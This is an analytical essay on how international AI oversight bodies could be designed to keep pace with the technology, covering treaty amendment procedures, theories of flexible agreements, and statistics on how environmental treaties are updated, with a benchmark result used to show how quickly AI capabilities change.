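# Designing international AI institutions that can adapt as the technology changes

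## How an AI oversight body could fall behind, and how treaties are changed

An international AI oversight body would be an organisation set up by several states, normally by treaty, to deal with AI risks that cross borders. Proposals vary widely, but the oversight work in them consists of four jobs: assessing the science, setting safety standards, verifying that states and companies comply, and restricting the development of dangerous systems. The literature review *International AI Institutions* covers forty-nine proposals for new bodies, many of them modelled on older organisations such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments, or the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material.

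No existing body does all four jobs. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists who was doing each job at the time. It names several bodies that were building agreement about risks, including the G7 and the International Telecommunication Union, and two private standards organisations that were working on safety standards. It names nobody monitoring compliance. For control of the inputs to AI, it lists only export controls on chips, which the United States, Japan and the Netherlands run as national measures.

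The founders of such a body will therefore design much of it from scratch, with the AI of that year in mind. *International AI Institutions* lists which rules should govern later changes to the body's mission and mandate (what its founders authorise it to do) as one of the questions that proposals leave open. This question matters more because AI changes quickly and treaties are slow to amend.

### Eight months on one test

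In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds reasoning tests for AI, launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions, so it has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. Its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that humans could solve every game and that frontier models, the most capable of the day, scored below 1%. Two models in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* scored 0.43% and 0.18%. On 17 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%.

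That figure comes from a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3%, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The difference is mainly due to memory. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a model on the standard setup carries forward only the notes it saves, while the adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. The standard score is better for comparing developers, but the adapted score is closer to what the model can do when set up well, which is probably what a safety regulator would want to know. On either figure, AI performance on the test rose from almost nothing to most or all of the possible score in eight months.

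The test shows how outdated one of a regulator's assumptions about AI can become between two annual meetings of a treaty's members. It cannot show that every such assumption is outdated, since the games have fixed rules and closed goals, and ARC Prize does not treat the result as proof of human-level general intelligence.

Treaty changes commonly take years. A rather extreme example is the treaty that sets out the general rules for making and changing treaties. The UK Treaty Series' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980) records that states began signing it in May 1969 and that it entered into force on 27 January 1980. The United Kingdom ratified it in June 1971, then waited more than eight years for enough other states to join. This was a new treaty, but an amendment that needs ratification has to go through much the same steps.

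But how quickly a treaty can change depends heavily on the amendment rules its drafters wrote into it. *Treaty amendment procedures* (Bélanger and Morin, 2023) counts 58 amendments to the 1974 convention on the safety of ships, more than one a year. Most of them went through by tacit acceptance, under which an adopted change takes effect on a set date unless enough states object.

### Four ways to fall behind

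A technical body can fail in four different ways when its subject changes.

An AI oversight body's rules can become outdated. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. A rule might cover every model that costs more than $100 million to train. On that trend, a developer could build an equally capable model for $1 million four years later, and the rule would not cover it. A compute threshold, which counts the operations used in training instead of the money, would become outdated more slowly because cheaper chips don't reduce the number of operations a developer needs. Better training methods do reduce that number, so the threshold would still become outdated.

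An oversight body's mandate can stop fitting the technology it oversees. An agency might, for example, have the right to inspect only the handful of companies that can afford to train the most capable models. Ho and colleagues warn that progress in algorithms and hardware could eventually put seriously harmful systems within reach of many actors. The agency might then have up-to-date rules for the big companies but no right to inspect the other actors who pose the danger.

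An oversight body's staff can lose competence. When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the November model, the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. A team that knew only the standard setup would have underrated it by 37 percentage points without making an obvious mistake. Before the launch, even ARC Prize's own specialists expected AI to need many more actions than people, including in games it could solve, but Astra used fewer than the human baseline on 96% of levels. A secretariat (the permanent staff of an international organisation) that hired its experts once and seldom retrained them would be unlikely to do better.

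An oversight body can also be captured, meaning that those it oversees, or a few powerful members, steer it away from its purpose. An inspectorate is vulnerable to this if it can examine a model only when the developer grants access, because a developer who can end the access can also bargain over what inspectors test and publish. Ho and colleagues name access to models as a main difficulty for a joint safety research project, and it would be a worse one for an inspectorate. An oversight body can also depend on developers for expertise. Of the eleven people who wrote *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, five listed a position or contract with Google DeepMind or OpenAI. This isn't evidence that they wrote in the companies' interest, since they were proposing a body that might one day constrain those companies. But a regulator that needs people like them will have to recruit from the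 firms it regulates or compete with those firms for staff.

These failures can make each other worse. Staff who have lost touch with the technology will be slow to notice that a threshold has stopped working, and will rely more on developers to explain what is going on. The remedies can also conflict. If a body can rewrite its rules in a few weeks, so can anyone who captures it. A slow procedure with many vetoes protects good rules from capture but also makes bad rules harder to correct, and there is no obvious way to get the first effect without the second.

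### How states make a treaty

How hard it is to fix a flawed provision depends on where it is in the treaty. The Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. Negotiators first adopt a text, which requires the consent of every state that helped draw it up. At an international conference, adoption instead requires two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule.

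Representatives then sign the treaty. Signature can bind a state if the treaty says so, but major treaties usually require ratification, the state's formal act of consent, which usually follows approval at home. Until it ratifies, a state that has signed must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it does not intend to join.

The last step is entry into force, when the treaty starts to bind the states that have consented to it. The negotiating states can make this depend on any date or number of ratifications. If they set neither, the treaty enters into force once all of them have consented. States can also agree to apply a treaty provisionally before then. These rules also apply to a founding treaty, which creates an organisation and sets its organs, powers and voting rules, but any special rules of the organisation take precedence.

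Many treaties put general duties in the main text, along with the institutional machinery if the treaty founds an institution, and put technical matter in an annex. Bélanger and Morin note that annexes to environmental treaties typically contain lists of species or substances, zones and limits. They found 491 amendment procedures in a collection of 691 environmental treaties, and 163 of those procedures applied specifically to annexes. Drafters often make the annex easier to change than the main text. An AI treaty could put a compute threshold or a list of required safety tests in an annex, and the institution's staff could propose updates as the technology changed. An outdated number may therefore be fairly easy to fix, but the mandate would normally stay in the main text, and changing it may require full negotiation and ratification.

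### How states change one

Bélanger and Morin break an amendment rule into three parts.

| Part | What it settles | Examples of possible rules |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Who must vote for the change | All parties; a majority of all parties; a majority of those present and voting |
| Entry into force | When the change takes effect | After every party ratifies; after a set share ratifies; on a set date unless enough parties object |
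| Coverage | Whom the change binds | Only parties that accept it; all parties except those that opt out; all parties |

How easily a treaty can be changed depends on its ratification rule as well as its voting rule. If two-thirds of the members can adopt a change but every member must ratify it before it takes effect, each member still has a veto and can use it quietly by not ratifying. Unanimity gives a state the most control over its own obligations, but Bélanger and Morin point out that it makes negotiation very hard and that changes most members would benefit from often fail. Majority rules reduce these problems, but a reluctant state then has to object in public, opt out of the change, or leave the treaty.

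If a treaty has no amendment rules of its own, the Vienna Convention's rules apply. Any party may propose a change, and every state that has consented to the treaty has a right to be notified of the proposal and to take part in negotiating it. The amendment is adopted and enters into force under the same rules as a new treaty. The most important rule for an AI body is in Article 40, which says that an amendment does not bind a party that does not accept it.

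Suppose that states A, B and C belong to an AI treaty with a compute threshold, and negotiate an amendment that lowers the threshold and takes effect once two of them ratify it. A and B ratify, but C refuses. The lower threshold now applies between A and B, while the old one still applies between each of them and C. If D joins later, then unless it declares otherwise, it belongs to the amended treaty in its relations with A and B, and to the unamended treaty in its relations with C. Lawyers can work with this arrangement, but a regulator would find it much harder, especially if the leading developer trains its models in C, because the amendment would not bind the country where it was needed.

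The Stockholm Convention of 2001 began with a list of 12 persistent chemical pollutants, and its members have added to the list several times. By Bélanger and Morin's count, Australia had accepted none of 20 additions, India eight and China 11. The treaty adapted in the sense that its list grew, but its members no longer share one set of obligations.

Article 40 applies "unless the treaty otherwise provides", so the founders of an AI body can write their own amendment rules. They could allow tacit acceptance for annexes, or let a majority bind everyone on a narrow class of technical questions. Lawyers disagree about how far to go. Some fear that states with few diplomats to follow every meeting will end up with duties they never agreed to. Others think that requiring everyone's consent blocks too much. For AI, the worry about small states seems to me less pressing than the worry about large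 ones. A rule on frontier models achieves little without the few states where companies build them, and those states are best placed to refuse a treaty that others can amend without their consent.

A state that thinks a treaty has become obsolete can also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The conditions are narrow. Among them, the parties must not have foreseen the change, and the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent. States that sign a treaty about a fast-moving technology would find it hard to argue that they did not foresee rapid change. Article 62 also only helps a state leave or suspend the treaty, and does not provide a way to improve the rules for the states that remain.

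### What each kind of evidence can show

No international AI agency has run long enough for anyone to compare designs directly, so the evidence must come from several sources, each with its own weakness.

Theory can explain why a powerful state might prefer a treaty that nobody can amend without its agreement, or why a large group might accept majority voting when a small one would not bother. Bélanger and Morin's ordering of amendment rules is based on similar reasoning, in which states choose procedures that serve their interests. But we cannot learn from theory how strong such motives are in practice, or whether the negotiators considered them at all.

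In Bélanger and Morin's data on hundreds of treaties, those with an explicit amendment procedure had 1.42 amendments on average, and those without one had 0.10. Procedures may make treaties more adaptable, but the difference could have other causes. Negotiators who expect to need changes are more likely to include a procedure, and the treaties with procedures also had more members (a median of 13, against 6 for those without). The number of amendments also doesn't show whether the changes were good or came in time.

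Case histories are the best evidence on how an institution adapts, because readers can follow a single change from the first warning to the new rule and see who pushed for it and what nearly stopped it. However, there are only a few, and none concerns AI. *International AI Institutions* cautions that proposals which draw on organisations founded decades ago may underestimate how much global governance has changed since, as states now often prefer to extend existing norms and institutions instead of creating new ones. A procedure that worked for ships in the 1970s might still work for AI, but states would first have to agree to it.

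The record of AI rules has none of these problems of distance, because it concerns the same technology, the same companies and mostly the same governments, but it is short. If an AI rule has stood for two years without amendment, its drafters may have chosen well, or nobody may have tried to change it yet, and two years of records are often too little to tell which.

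## Theory: why states make agreements easy or hard to change

Amendment rules are part of the bargain in a treaty, and a state that gives up its veto over later changes expects something in return. In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) explained such bargains by assuming that states create and design institutions to further their own goals. They asked how the design varies with how tempting it is to cheat, how hard the gains are to divide, how many states take part, and how uncertain those states are about the consequences. They called their answers conjectures because they argued for them from related formal models without deriving them.

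One account distinguishes two kinds of flexibility in international agreements, adaptive and transformative. Adaptive flexibility lets a state depart from a rule without changing the rule. World trade rules, for example, let a government temporarily restrict steel imports when they surge. Transformative flexibility lets the members change the rules themselves, perhaps through a sunset clause, under which the agreement expires unless they renew it. An AI treaty with generous escape clauses and no revision procedure would let states depart from its rules in a crisis, but an outdated compute threshold would remain in force for all members.

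States that are uncertain about the future have reason to want both flexibility, so that they aren't stuck with a bad bargain, and a veto, because they can't tell what other members will propose later. Koremenos and colleagues offer both conjectures but consider each separately, so they don't explain what happens when a veto blocks revisions that new information makes necessary. The drafters of the Antarctic Treaty dealt with this problem by requiring unanimous consent for changes only during the first thirty years. After that, any member could press for renegotiation under majority rule, and by then members knew much better how the treaty worked.

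The number of members also affects how easily states can change an agreement. A large group must give up individual vetoes to decide much, and renegotiating still takes a lot of time and effort. According to Koremenos and colleagues, states renegotiated commodity agreements with about forty members much less often than monetary agreements among the G7. When renegotiation is too difficult, members can instead give a smaller body the power to adjust the terms.

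### Learning who gains

*Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos, 2001) formally models when states should plan to renegotiate an agreement. In the model, two states could both gain from cooperating but don't know how the gains will be divided, and they can find out only by trying the agreement. According to notes on the paper from the blog Monotonous Menagerie (2011), the model's assumptions include that states care about the future, dislike risk, and cannot feasibly write a treaty that covers every contingency, and that both renegotiating and breaking an agreement are costly.

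The simplest version has two periods. Each state first names the division of expected gains it wants, and they go on only if their demands match. They then choose between one agreement for both periods and two one-period agreements with a renegotiation in between. After the first period they see the results, but these are noisy, since a state's economy may have grown because of the agreement or for some unrelated reason. Both states update their beliefs. If they planned to renegotiate, they bear the cost of doing so and realign the division. If they didn't, a state that has done badly must either put up with it or break the agreement and bear the cost of that.

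A simplified calculation shows how uncertainty and noise affect whether states should plan to renegotiate. Suppose the agreement shifts an unknown amount from one state to the other in each period. Let U be the variance of that amount and N the variance of the noise in the results. If both follow bell curves, the states can use one period of results to predict and correct U²/(U + N) of the variance. Suppose also that renegotiating is worthwhile only if it removes at least 2 units of variance. If U is 4 and N is 1, it removes 3.2, so the states should plan to renegotiate. If N rises to 12, it removes only 1 because the noise obscures the agreement's effect, so they should sign a permanent deal. If U and N are both 1, it removes only 0.5 because there is little to learn, so they should again sign a permanent deal.

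The model predicts a permanent deal when states already know roughly who will gain, when noise would keep them from finding out, or when renegotiating is burdensome. It predicts one renegotiation when states have a lot to learn about who gains and can learn it from the agreement's results. Once they have learned how the gains are distributed, they have little reason to renegotiate again, so the second agreement is permanent.

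Koremenos's own example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had an initial term of 25 years, with review conferences every few years. Some early fears, such as that the treaty would obstruct European integration, proved groundless, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. The extension fits the model, though power may also explain part of it, since the United States had become the main champion of a permanent treaty, as *Networked Nonproliferation* recounts.

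A single renegotiation isn't enough if the world keeps changing. The 2001 model leaves out changes in bargaining power. Koremenos took these up in a separate theory, which *Can Cooperation Survive Changes in Bargaining Power?* (Koremenos 2002) applied to coffee. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave each exporting country a quota to raise and steady the price, and relied on importing countries to enforce the quotas. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, but many African producers, whose capacity was growing fast, wanted a more flexible arrangement. Quota shares also determined voting weights, so a permanent division would have settled both income and power.

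*Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) argues that a limited term made the dispute solvable, because each side had to accept the division of quotas for only a few years. The members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in the 1962 agreement to 30.8% in the 1983 agreement.

The coffee case suits the theory fairly well because the exporters were arguing over one number, and anyone could see roughly how much coffee each of them grew. But it is an illustration, which is weaker evidence than a test. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, did test the link between uncertainty and limited duration on a random sample of agreements, and found support for it.

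The states in Koremenos's models can respond to bad news by dividing the gains again. If states can only stay or leave, learning who benefits can end an agreement that makes them better off in total. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) models an agreement between two states that favours one of them, but neither knows which. Only the favoured state receives rewards, which arrive at random. Suppose each state could earn 1 a year outside the agreement, and that inside it the favoured state earns 3 a year on average and the other earns nothing. If the two states are otherwise alike, each stays only while it believes it has at least a one-in-three chance of being the favoured one. The first reward reveals which state is favoured, so the other leaves, and their combined earnings fall from an average of 3 a year to 2.

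Bowen and colleagues apply this model to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, the final court for trade disputes. The United States learned from repeated losses that the body would rule against its import restrictions, and disabled it in 2019. A renegotiation clause might not have prevented that, but such a clause does let a losing state ask for new terms instead of leaving. The model also implies, surprisingly, that slower rulings can do good when outsiders benefit from an agreement, because they keep both members unsure whom the rulings will favor, which gives both a reason to stay.

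### How many states must agree

With only two states, both have to accept any new division, but a body with 190 members has to decide how many of them must agree. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed this choice by asking what a member loses under each voting rule. The other members may take a decision that harms it, a loss Buchanan and Tullock called an external cost. It also loses the time and effort it spends on reaching decisions.

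In *The Rule of Unanimity* (1962), Buchanan and Tullock showed that external costs, the harm members suffer from the group's decisions, are lowest when everyone must agree, because each member can veto whatever would harm it. If reaching a decision cost nothing, a rational member would always choose unanimity. Their next chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, explains why a group might require less. Decisions become more costly to reach as the required share approaches the whole group, because each remaining member can withhold its agreement until it gets concessions. The best rule minimizes the sum of external and decision-making costs. Up to that point, requiring one more vote reduces external costs by more than it raises bargaining costs, and beyond it the increase in bargaining costs is larger.

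One institution can therefore sensibly use different voting rules for different decisions. A simple majority is enough to decide the format of a safety report, because an outvoted state loses little. But a state will want a veto, or something close to one, over whether it may train its largest models, since it could lose a great deal if the vote went against it.

Suppose each of 190 states agrees to an amendment with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The chance that all of them agree is 0.98 to the power of 190, or about 2.2%. Under a two-thirds rule, the amendment needs 127 states and fails only if at least 64 refuse. On average fewer than four would refuse, so it is practically certain to pass. For a 50% chance of unanimity, each state would have to agree with probability of about 0.996.

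But states don't decide independently. They follow allies and react to the same news. The table shows the results under different assumptions about how their decisions are linked. In every row, each state still agrees 98% of the time.

| How the 190 states decide | Chance that all agree | Chance that two-thirds agree |
|---|---|---|
| Each state independently | 2.2% | Almost 100% |
| In ten solid blocs of 19 states | 82% | Almost 100% |
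| All accept 19 proposals in 20, and on the twentieth each state agrees with probability 0.6 | 95% | 95% |

When members' objections are concentrated on the same proposals, unanimity does much better than 2%. In the last row, majority rule has almost no advantage because most proposals face no opposition and the rest face too much to pass under either rule.

Amendments can also pass less often under unanimity than the calculation suggests. If 189 states are certain to accept every proposal and one is certain to refuse, the average rate of agreement is 99.5% and no proposal ever passes. The voting rule also affects how states behave. A state whose consent is required may refuse a change it likes, hoping the others will offer it something in return for its vote. Drafters who expect this may weaken a proposal until nobody objects, so a high success rate under unanimity might only mean that the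 amendments changed little.

### Objections to easy change

The most obvious objection to making agreements easy to change is that they then commit the parties to less. A government that expects a new rule next year may put off passing laws and training inspectors to apply the current one. Renegotiation can even penalise good behaviour. If a country has invested in making its emissions cheaper to cut, the others can ask it for deeper cuts in the next round, so countries may invest less when talks are coming up. Likewise, if a state had become good at checking its own AI developers, the others might expect it to accept stricter checks.

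Koremenos replies that the length of an agreement is a poor measure of commitment. The coffee agreements expired every few years but required a lot of their members, while the permanent convention against racial discrimination arguably required less. Uncertainty is also a major reason why states break agreements, and Koremenos infers in *Flexibility provisions in the design of international law* (2016) that states will break agreements less often if the agreements allow for uncertainty. This reply is good when events have made a rule outdated, but weaker when a state merely finds the rule inconvenient. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal describe a model of escape clauses by Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner, who concluded that a state must face some penalty for using such a clause, or governments will invoke it cynically.

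Powerful states can also use a revision to reopen a bargain. Koremenos and colleagues accept that renegotiation lets a state hold up cooperation to increase its own share. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (2010) argues that a state expecting to grow stronger has more to lose from terms that are hard to leave, so it will often demand a larger share at the start or an easier exit, such as a sunset clause.

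A sunset clause also affects states' bargaining power because it changes what happens if talks fail. An agreement with no expiry date stays in force, while one that has expired leaves no rules in place. The state that would do best without rules can use that prospect to get the terms it wants.

But a powerful state can also reopen a rigid agreement, by ignoring it or walking out. Making a deal permanent also makes the first negotiation more difficult. Koremenos and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon's argument that states bargain harder when they will have to live with the result for longer. The problem with sunset clauses remains, even though rigidity doesn't solve unequal power either. Drafters can reduce the problem by keeping the old rules in force until the members agree on new ones.

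The disagreement about consent is harder to resolve because it concerns states that must obey a change they voted against. Defenders of consent point out that when a majority of other states can change a country's duties, the country's parliament has not approved the new duties, and its citizens cannot vote out the governments that imposed them. A state may also refuse to comply with a decision it considers illegitimate, which undermines both the decision and the institution's authority.

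Guzman argues in *The Consent Problem in International Law* that this protection has a serious drawback. If every state can refuse a change, only changes that benefit every affected state can succeed. The requirement stops harmful reforms, but it also stops reforms that would help nearly everyone, so it favours existing rules. Other critics argue that unlimited freedom to refuse doesn't even protect sovereignty, because every other state has the same freedom. This argument has some force for AI, since a state that rejects limits on dangerous development may expose its neighbours to a risk they never consented to.

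A milder remedy is to give more weight to soft law, meaning standards that do not formally bind states but that states face pressure to follow. States can also consent in advance, by ratifying a treaty that explicitly allows a majority of its parties to amend it. Advance consent is more convincing for a narrow class of technical changes than for changes to the mandate, because with technical changes a parliament can see roughly what it is giving away.

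### Predictions for AI

States negotiating over AI would face great uncertainty, and a few of them would have most of the power. The uncertainty should lead them to prefer agreements that last a fixed time, with planned renegotiation. New models keep changing who leads and what the risks are, so a series of agreements, like those on coffee, seems more likely than a single renegotiation. But the coffee quotas lasted six to eight years at a time, and AI can change greatly in less than a year. States cannot renegotiate a treaty that quickly, so they have reason to let a smaller body update the technical rules.

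Planned renegotiation is less useful when noise makes it hard to separate an agreement's effects from other causes. If five years pass after an AI treaty without a disaster, the rules may have worked, or the danger may have been smaller than people feared. A state whose AI industry has fallen behind will also struggle to tell whether the treaty or its own companies are to blame. In Koremenos's model, this much noise could lead states back to a permanent deal, even though they are very uncertain. Inspections and shared incident records would make the treaty's effects easier to identify, and so make renegotiation more worthwhile.

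Concentrated power makes unequal control more likely. Koremenos's *(Re)discovering the continent* (2016) predicts that powerful states will seek weighted votes or one-sided monitoring when an institution depends on them. The states that host the leading AI developers would probably ask for at least that much, and any that expected to pull further ahead would also want to be able to leave easily. They might prefer to deal only with each other, since a small group is easier to renegotiate with. If five states each agreed to a change with probability 0.98, independently, all five would agree 90% of the time. But these states have the most to lose from a new restriction, and if each agreed with probability 0.7, all five would agree only 17% of the time.

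The theory therefore implies that states are more likely to create a small club with vetoes and easy exit than a universal body that amends its rules by majority. If they create a wider body, they will probably keep vetoes over its mandate but accept looser rules for amending its technical annexes. Such a body would struggle to extend its inspections to new kinds of developer, because any state with a veto could block the change to protect its own companies.

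## Statistics: which treaties are updated

In 2013, 500 new agreements entered into force and states modified another 248, according to *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2016). Researchers can use counts like these to check whether states guard their vetoes as the theory predicts, and whether treaties with looser rules change more often.

Bélanger and Morin studied 691 environmental treaties from 1857 to 2015, each with at least three member states. Almost half of them, 335, contain rules for amending the text or the annexes. Some contain more than one set of rules, so there are 491 procedures in total. About a third of new environmental treaties had such rules until the end of the 1960s, and almost 70% did by the early 2000s. But the rules have not become looser, and vetoes are about as common in recent procedures as in old ones.

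### Four types of procedure

Rules for adopting treaty changes, bringing them into force and deciding which states they bind can combine in 124 ways, and Bélanger and Morin found 52 of these in use. They sorted them into four types. Under a hard veto, every member must accept a change before it takes effect, and it then binds them all. Under a soft veto, every member must still agree to adopt a change, but it can take effect before all of them have ratified it, and it binds only those that accept it. Under a soft majority, a majority can adopt a change, but any state can opt out. Under a hard majority, a majority can adopt a change that binds every state that stays in the treaty.

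| Type | Who must adopt | Who must accept before it takes effect | Whom it binds | Share of procedures | Average amendments per treaty | Median members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | Vienna Convention rules | Vienna Convention rules | Vienna Convention rules | – | 0.10 | 6 |
| Hard veto | Usually all members | All members | All members | 34% | 0.87 | 8 |
| Soft veto | All members | Usually a set share | Members that accept | 20% | 0.62 | 13 |
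| Soft majority | A majority | Usually a set share | Members that accept or do not object | 39% | 2.75 | 38 |
| Hard majority | A majority | Usually a set share | All that remain members | 6% | 1.40 | 30 |

The United Nations climate convention has a soft majority. If its members cannot reach consensus, three-quarters of those voting can adopt an amendment, which takes effect once three-quarters of the members have ratified it and binds only those that have. The International Tropical Timber Agreement has a hard majority. Timber producers and consumers each hold 1,000 votes as a group, and an amendment needs two-thirds of the votes cast by producers and 60% of those cast by consumers. Once enough members of both groups have ratified it, the rest must ratify within 90 days or cease to be members. The founders of an AI body could similarly divide votes between states that develop frontier models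 and states that only use them, so that neither group could change the rules alone.

The survey contains very little evidence about majorities that impose new duties on unwilling members. Only 16 procedures could bind a state to a change it had rejected, unless it left the treaty. Most of these cover minor matters or protect the states with the most at stake. For example, an amendment to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty can bind a state that has not agreed to it, but each of the original parties, the only members able to carry out the banned tests, has a veto. A few treaties do let a majority impose serious duties on all members, but by Bélanger and Morin's count, states had never amended any of them.

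Treaties with a soft veto have fewer amendments on average than treaties with a hard one, so the averages don't rise steadily as the rules loosen, and the table doesn't prove that looser rules produce more change. The difference is clearer between the two types of treaty that require unanimity for adoption and the two that don't.

The row for treaties with no procedure is also a problem for the causal reading. Treaties with a hard veto have almost nine times as many amendments as these treaties, even though a hard veto is hardly easier to use than the Vienna Convention's default rules. Easier rules cannot explain much of that gap, so the negotiators' expectation of change probably matters more. The high average for soft majorities may have a similar explanation. About 45% of those procedures apply only to annexes, which need frequent updating anyway, compared with 25% of the other types.

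The averages also don't show how few treaties states amend at all. Treaties with an amendment procedure average 1.42 amendments, but the average is 5.58 among those amended at least once. Dividing the first number by the second implies that states had amended only about a quarter of the treaties with a procedure. The same calculation gives about 4% for treaties without one. An AI treaty could therefore easily go unamended even if it has a good amendment clause.

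### Power and distrust

Bélanger and Morin measured inequality among a treaty's members by taking the richest member's share of their combined GDP and subtracting the share it would have if all members had the same GDP. If a treaty has five members and the richest has 60% of their GDP, the score is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. The median score is 0.30 for treaties with no amendment procedure and 0.23 for treaties with one. Hard vetoes are also associated with inequality. A quarter of them are in treaties that score above about 0.51, while for each of the other types, the top quarter starts at 0.30 or lower.

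The United States and Russia both tend to belong to treaties with hard vetoes, which fits the prediction that powerful states avoid rules that would let others change a treaty without them. China is more often in treaties with soft majorities, but this is weak evidence that it would accept majority rule on AI, because it had signed fewer of the agreements (90, against an average of 174 for the other states in the comparison). It also mostly joined large global treaties, where majority rules are common regardless of who takes part.

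None of these comparisons holds other factors constant. Hard vetoes are most common in small treaties, where unanimity is easier to reach, so some of the apparent effect of power may be due to treaty size. Bélanger and Morin present the link as a hypothesis for others to test.

Unlike inequality, distrust between states seems to lead them to build more ways to adjust into their agreements. In *A springboard or a safeguard?*, Laurens (2024) examined 1,137 environmental agreements for features that help members adjust them later, including monitoring, advisory committees, amendment rules and standing bodies. Agreements had more of these features when the negotiating states had less in common in their political preferences, past negotiations and culture. This supports the explanation that states add the features because they distrust each other and want a way to respond if things go badly, rather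 than because they trust each other and plan to do more together.

Rivalry between the United States and China might therefore give them a reason to build review and revision into an AI treaty. The two findings are compatible because a treaty can have inspections, regular reports and a standing committee and still let each powerful member veto what happens next.

### The price of opting out

Soft rules divide a treaty's members, and Bélanger and Morin measure the division by counting pairs of states. A treaty with six members has 15 pairs. If one member stays outside an amendment, the old text still governs its relations with the other five, which make up five of the 15 pairs. If two stay outside, the old text governs nine pairs.

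The Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants shows how states can remain unbound by a treaty's updates. Australia, for example, had accepted none of the 20 substances that members had added. The convention's usual rule for annexes is tacit acceptance. Under the text in the University of Oregon's treaty database, a new listing takes effect one year after the United Nations notifies the members, for every member that has not objected. But on joining, a state can declare that new listings will bind it only if it ratifies them. The United Nations' *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* lists 18 of the 186 parties as having made this declaration, including Australia, Canada, China, India and Russia.

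Australia therefore stayed out without having to object 20 times. New Zealand made no such declaration, so it had to give notice to stay out. According to the University of Oregon's *Amendments to Annexes A, B and C to the Stockholm Convention*, it notified the United Nations in August 2010 that it could not yet accept a set of new listings, and withdrew the notice in December 2016. Two countries are too few to show that the default caused the difference between them.

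Australia's inaction doesn't seem to come from opposition to the bans. The Department of Agriculture's *Stockholm Convention* explains that parliament must ratify the listing of each chemical separately. The convention's members listed PFOS, one of the long-lasting chemicals known as PFAS, in 2009. The Parliament of Australia's *PFAS policy, regulation and coordination* found that Australia had no suitable national framework for managing the environmental risks of PFAS until 2021, and that the country's ban on PFOS and two related groups of chemicals began only in July 2025. Australia still needed other measures, such as customs controls, before it could ratify the listing, and an environment official could not give a date.

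If an AI treaty had the same option, its updates could fail to bind slow governments as well as hostile ones. A compute threshold that took effect in one country 16 years late would be useless there, and companies could move their training runs to that country in the meantime. New listings under the Stockholm Convention take a year to bind even the members that accept them by default. The United Nations notified members of one set of listings on 26 February 2024, and the convention's secretariat gives 26 February 2025 as the date they took effect. AI models went from below 1% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in less than a year.

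### What comes before a change

In *Checking for Updates*, Laurens, Hollway and Morin (2023) studied the timing of changes to 371 environmental treaties from 1945 to 2015. States had changed 141 of them at least once, either by amendment or by adding a protocol (a supplementary treaty).

The method comes from medical research on events that can happen to a patient more than once. It measures the time from when states sign a treaty to when they adopt the first change, and then from each change to the next. Treaties that never change stay in the analysis, because a long wait without a change is also information. The model compares treaties that change after a given wait with those that could have changed then but didn't. Its results are hazard ratios. A ratio of 2 means that changes arrive at twice the rate, other measured factors being equal.

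Laurens and colleagues assumed that states update a treaty when they learn something they did not know when they negotiated it. They therefore predicted that four things would make change come faster: many signatories failing to ratify, many new states joining, regular meetings of the treaty's members, and a formal way for outsiders such as scientists, companies and campaign groups to contribute. They also checked whether written rules for later changes made a difference.

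| Feature of the treaty | Ratio for all changes | Protocols only | Amendments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signatory has ratified, compared with all | 26 to 42 | 86 | 67 |
| New members, for each 2.7-fold increase | 1.4 to 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Regular meeting of members | No clear effect | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Formal channel for outsiders | No clear effect | No clear effect | 0.4 |
| Written rules for later changes | About 2 | No clear effect | 5.2 |

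The figures for ratification look enormous because they compare two extremes. If a quarter of the signatories don't ratify, the same estimates imply that a treaty changes 2.3 to 2.5 times as often as it would under full ratification, which is still a large difference.

Laurens and colleagues' explanation is that negotiators may ignore a state that complains during the talks, but if it signs and then does not ratify, the others learn that its complaint was serious and may offer better terms. China and India, for example, stayed out of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer until its members had agreed to a fund for developing countries. The statistics can't confirm that this is the usual reason. A hard problem might both discourage states from ratifying and require more revision, although the model adjusts for the treaty's subject and for how far its signatories disagreed in United Nations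 votes.

If the explanation is right, many updates are concessions to holdouts and have little to do with new knowledge. A state with a leading AI industry could sign a treaty, withhold ratification, and wait for a weaker version, which would count as a successful adaptation in the data.

New members can change a treaty's direction as well as its details. Ten countries that mostly wanted to keep whaling sustainable created the whaling convention in 1946. By 1982 it had 37 members, many with no whaling industry, and they set the commercial catch limit to zero. An AI body open to all states could likewise move from setting safety standards for frontier models to banning those models. This possibility gives the states that host the developers another reason to want a veto.

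The result for regular meetings is less stable than the table suggests. Laurens and colleagues find it when they separate protocols from amendments or remove the most frequently changed treaties, but not in the full sample. The convention on pollution from ships, the most frequently changed treaty, has no regular meeting of its own.

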